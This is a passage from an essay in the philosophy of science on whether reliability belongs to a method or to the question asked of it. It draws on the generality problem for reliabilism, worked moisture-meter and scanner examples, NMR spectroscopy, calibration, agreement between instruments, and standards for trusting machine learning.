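American courts ask a similar question about expert witnesses. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and concluded that a defect caused it to fail. The Supreme Court asked whether the expert's approach was a reasonable way to reach that conclusion about that tyre, not whether such an inspection is reasonable in general. As the legal scholar Michael Risinger puts it, an area of expertise might be dependable in other contexts but not for the "task at hand".

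### The generality problem

In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs (Goldman 1979). But the particular sequence of events behind any belief can be described as many different types of process. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) argues that reliabilists have no principled way to choose between these descriptions.

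In their example, Smith, who is good at identifying trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple nearby. The figures below are invented.

| Description of the process | Share of beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| Identifying something by looking at it | 90% |
| Identifying a tree through a window | 75% |
| Identifying a nearby maple by its leaves in sunlight | 99% |
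| Forming this belief about this tree at this moment | 100% |

All four descriptions fit the same event. The narrowest is useless for judging Smith because it covers a single belief. It counts as 100% reliable whenever that belief is true, so by that standard even a lucky guess would be justified.

Stating the question removes part of the problem. If people who know both maples and oaks ask in daylight which of the two is outside this window, that excludes foggy nights and people who have never seen a maple. But someone could still state the question more broadly or narrowly. Goldman's driver, Henry, is reliable at identifying barns across the whole country and unreliable in the district full of barn facades. Both assessments are correct, and the definition of reliability doesn't determine which one to use when judging Henry.

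Some philosophers, such as Mark Heller, reply that the context of a conversation picks out the relevant type of process. Conee and Feldman doubt that context is specific enough to pick out just one. They also want the choice to be principled, so letting each user of the evidence choose a question won't satisfy them. Reliabilists need a single verdict on whether Smith's belief is justified, while a scientist can accept several reliabilities for one instrument and use the one that fits the task.

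Scientists still face a practical version of the problem, because narrowing the question makes a reliability figure more relevant but leaves less evidence for it. Suppose a scanner gave the right answer for 900 of 1,000 patients, but for only 14 of the 20 who had a metal hip. The next patient has a metal hip. The overall figure of 90% is precise, but it mostly describes patients without one. The 70% figure is for patients with metal hips, but it comes from only 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

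### Calculating reliability from the instrument's properties

The best argument that reliability belongs to the method comes from instruments such as the two gamma cameras. An engineer can measure a camera's blur, noise and sensitivity once, without knowing how anyone will use it, and then calculate how well it will perform any task. Similarly, anyone who knows a ladder's length can work out which walls it will reach.

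The calculation does need other information, however. Let *P*(*d*|*x*) be the chance that the instrument produces data *d* from a specimen of kind *x*. This is the instrument's response, and it includes the blur and noise. Let π(*x*) be the share of specimens that are of kind *x*, and *a*(*d*) the answer that the user draws from the data. Then

reliability = Σₓ π(*x*) Σ_d *P*(*d*|*x*) *C*(*a*(*d*), *x*),

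where *C* is 1 if the answer is right for that specimen, or close enough, and 0 if it isn't. The engineer's measurements supply only *P*(*d*|*x*). The calculation also requires a model of the specimens (π), a rule for getting from data to answers (*a*), and a decision about which alternatives to distinguish and how much error to tolerate (*C*).

Suppose a meter measures the moisture in wheat with no systematic error and a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. At farm A, half the loads contain 12% moisture and half contain 18%. At farm B, half contain 14.5% and half contain 15.5%. If the farmers take the readings at face value, the meter's reliability is as follows.

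| Question | Farm A | Farm B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the moisture above 15%? | 99.9% | 69% |
| What is the moisture, to within 1 point? | 68% | 68% |
| What is the moisture, to within 2 points? | 95% | 95% |

The meter responds the same way in every case, but its reliability ranges from 68% to 99.9%. Reliability also depends on how the farmer uses the readings. If the farmer at A knows that every load is at either 12% or 18% and reports whichever is closer to the reading, the answer will be within 1 point 99.9% of the time instead of 68%. The farmer at B could be within 1 point every time by always answering 15%, without switching the meter on. As with the stuck detector, that perfect score would be no evidence about any particular load.

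The response can therefore belong to the method, while reliability depends on both the response and the question. Blackwell's theorem shows that the response alone is sometimes enough to rank two instruments for every question, but the response still doesn't determine how often either instrument will be right.

Even the response may be hard to specify permanently, because *x* has to include everything about a specimen that affects the data. Many grain meters detect water through the grain's electrical properties, which also depend on the type of grain and its temperature, so a meter's figures for wheat may not apply to barley. Engineers know most of what affects a gamma camera, but nobody has a comparable list for chemical fixation, whose effect on a protein can depend even on the fluorescent tag attached to the protein. The response of an image restoration network depends on its training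 examples, so a laboratory that retrains the network has to measure the response again.

### Carrying trust over to a new question

Scientists can't test every method on every question in advance. When they trust a method on a new question, they usually rely on a theory of how the instrument works, calibration with known samples, or agreement with other methods. Philosopher Sandra Mitchell's *Instrumental Perspectivism* (2019) examines how this works for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which biologists use to find out how the atoms in a protein are arranged.

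Biologists place a concentrated solution of the protein in a strong magnetic field, which aligns the protein's hydrogen nuclei. A radio pulse disturbs the alignment, and as the nuclei realign, they emit radio waves that neighbouring atoms slightly alter. Biologists infer the distances and angles between atoms from these signals and the protein's amino acid sequence.

The theory behind NMR describes how atomic nuclei behave in magnetic fields. It doesn't assume any particular protein structure, so it applies equally to a protein that nobody has studied before. Mitchell argues that this is why biologists can trust NMR to test rival proposals about a protein's structure. A theory can also show where a method may be unreliable. An engineer who understands the moisture meter knows that it will probably still be accurate on another wheat farm but may not be on barley.

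A correct theory doesn't guarantee that a particular machine works. According to Mitchell, an attempt at NMR in 1936 produced no measurable signal, and results reported in 1941 weren't replicable enough. Two laboratories, at Stanford and Harvard, succeeded in 1946. A correct theory isn't always necessary either. Physicists got good evidence from bubble chambers before they understood how the bubbles formed.

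Results can also outlast the theories of the people who produced them. *Perspectival Instruments* (Creţu, 2022) argues this from the history of the cloud chamber (an earlier particle detector) and from the classification of stars. Astronomers at Harvard sorted stars by the lines in their spectra before anyone knew that the order mainly reflected temperature. Later astronomers could keep the classes and use them to answer a question the Harvard astronomers couldn't have answered.

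Calibration can justify trusting an instrument on new kinds of samples if scientists know how the instrument works. Mitchell draws on the philosopher Eran Tal's distinction between black-box and white-box calibration. In black-box calibration, a laboratory feeds an instrument samples with known values and records the readings. In white-box calibration, the laboratory also models the steps between sample and reading. Black-box calibration of the moisture meter on 50 samples of wheat gives little reason to trust it on barley. White-box calibration could give more reason to trust it if the laboratory knew how the electrical properties of the two grains differed.

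Tal also sets two conditions for comparing instruments. Their results must agree within the uncertainties the laboratories report, and those uncertainties must come from adequate models of how each instrument works. Without the second condition, two thermometers that read 20 °C and 26 °C could count as agreeing if each laboratory simply declared an uncertainty of 5 °C.

In 1970 Kurt Wüthrich reported that NMR and X-ray studies could give similar structures for proteins, which Mitchell describes as a pivotal moment for NMR. The X-ray studies used crystals, and NMR used proteins in solution. A distortion caused by crystallising a protein, or a mistake in interpreting NMR's radio signals, would affect only one of the two methods. But both methods normally use purified protein, so their agreement is weaker evidence about a protein's shape in a crowded living cell.

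Agreement between instruments is a general reason for trust only when their likely errors are different. Suppose two methods each show a certain false structure in 10% of samples, independently of each other. Both will show it in only 1% of samples. If they also share a preparation step that creates the structure in 5% of samples, both will show it in about 6%. Adding a third method that uses the same step reduces the rate of false agreement only to about 5.1%, and adding more such methods cannot bring it below 5%.

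The example bears on a disagreement about how to make measurements trustworthy. The philosopher Hasok Chang recommends making as few extra assumptions as possible. Tal recommends varying the sources of uncertainty, however many assumptions each instrument requires. Mitchell thinks what scientists assume matters more than how much they assume. The example supports Tal and Mitchell, because one shared assumption can make measurements less trustworthy than several separate ones would.

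Mitchell then argues for holding machine learning to the same standards as NMR. Those standards are theoretical reasons to think that a learning method suits the problem, results that others can replicate, and agreement with other methods. Mitchell cites a 2018 article in *Science* about a "replication crisis" in AI, in which researchers couldn't replicate a benchmark they wanted to use to test a new algorithm. Mitchell doesn't claim that any particular program meets these standards.

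The theoretical standard is harder for neural networks to meet. The theory of NMR explains why a new protein makes little difference to how the instrument works. The theory of a learning rule explains how a network reduces its errors on training examples, but usually not how it will handle unfamiliar ones. The networks that Belthangady and Royer tested on an old English word differed in their training examples, so knowing the learning rule wouldn't have been enough to tell which to trust.

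Researchers can do better by building knowledge of the subject into the network. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that design choices based on theory can give a network's structure empirical meaning, unlike that of generic networks that people apply to any data. Chemists, for example, can design a network so that rotating a molecule never changes the energy it predicts, even at angles missing from the training examples. This design doesn't assure them that the prediction will be accurate for a molecule containing an element missing from those examples.
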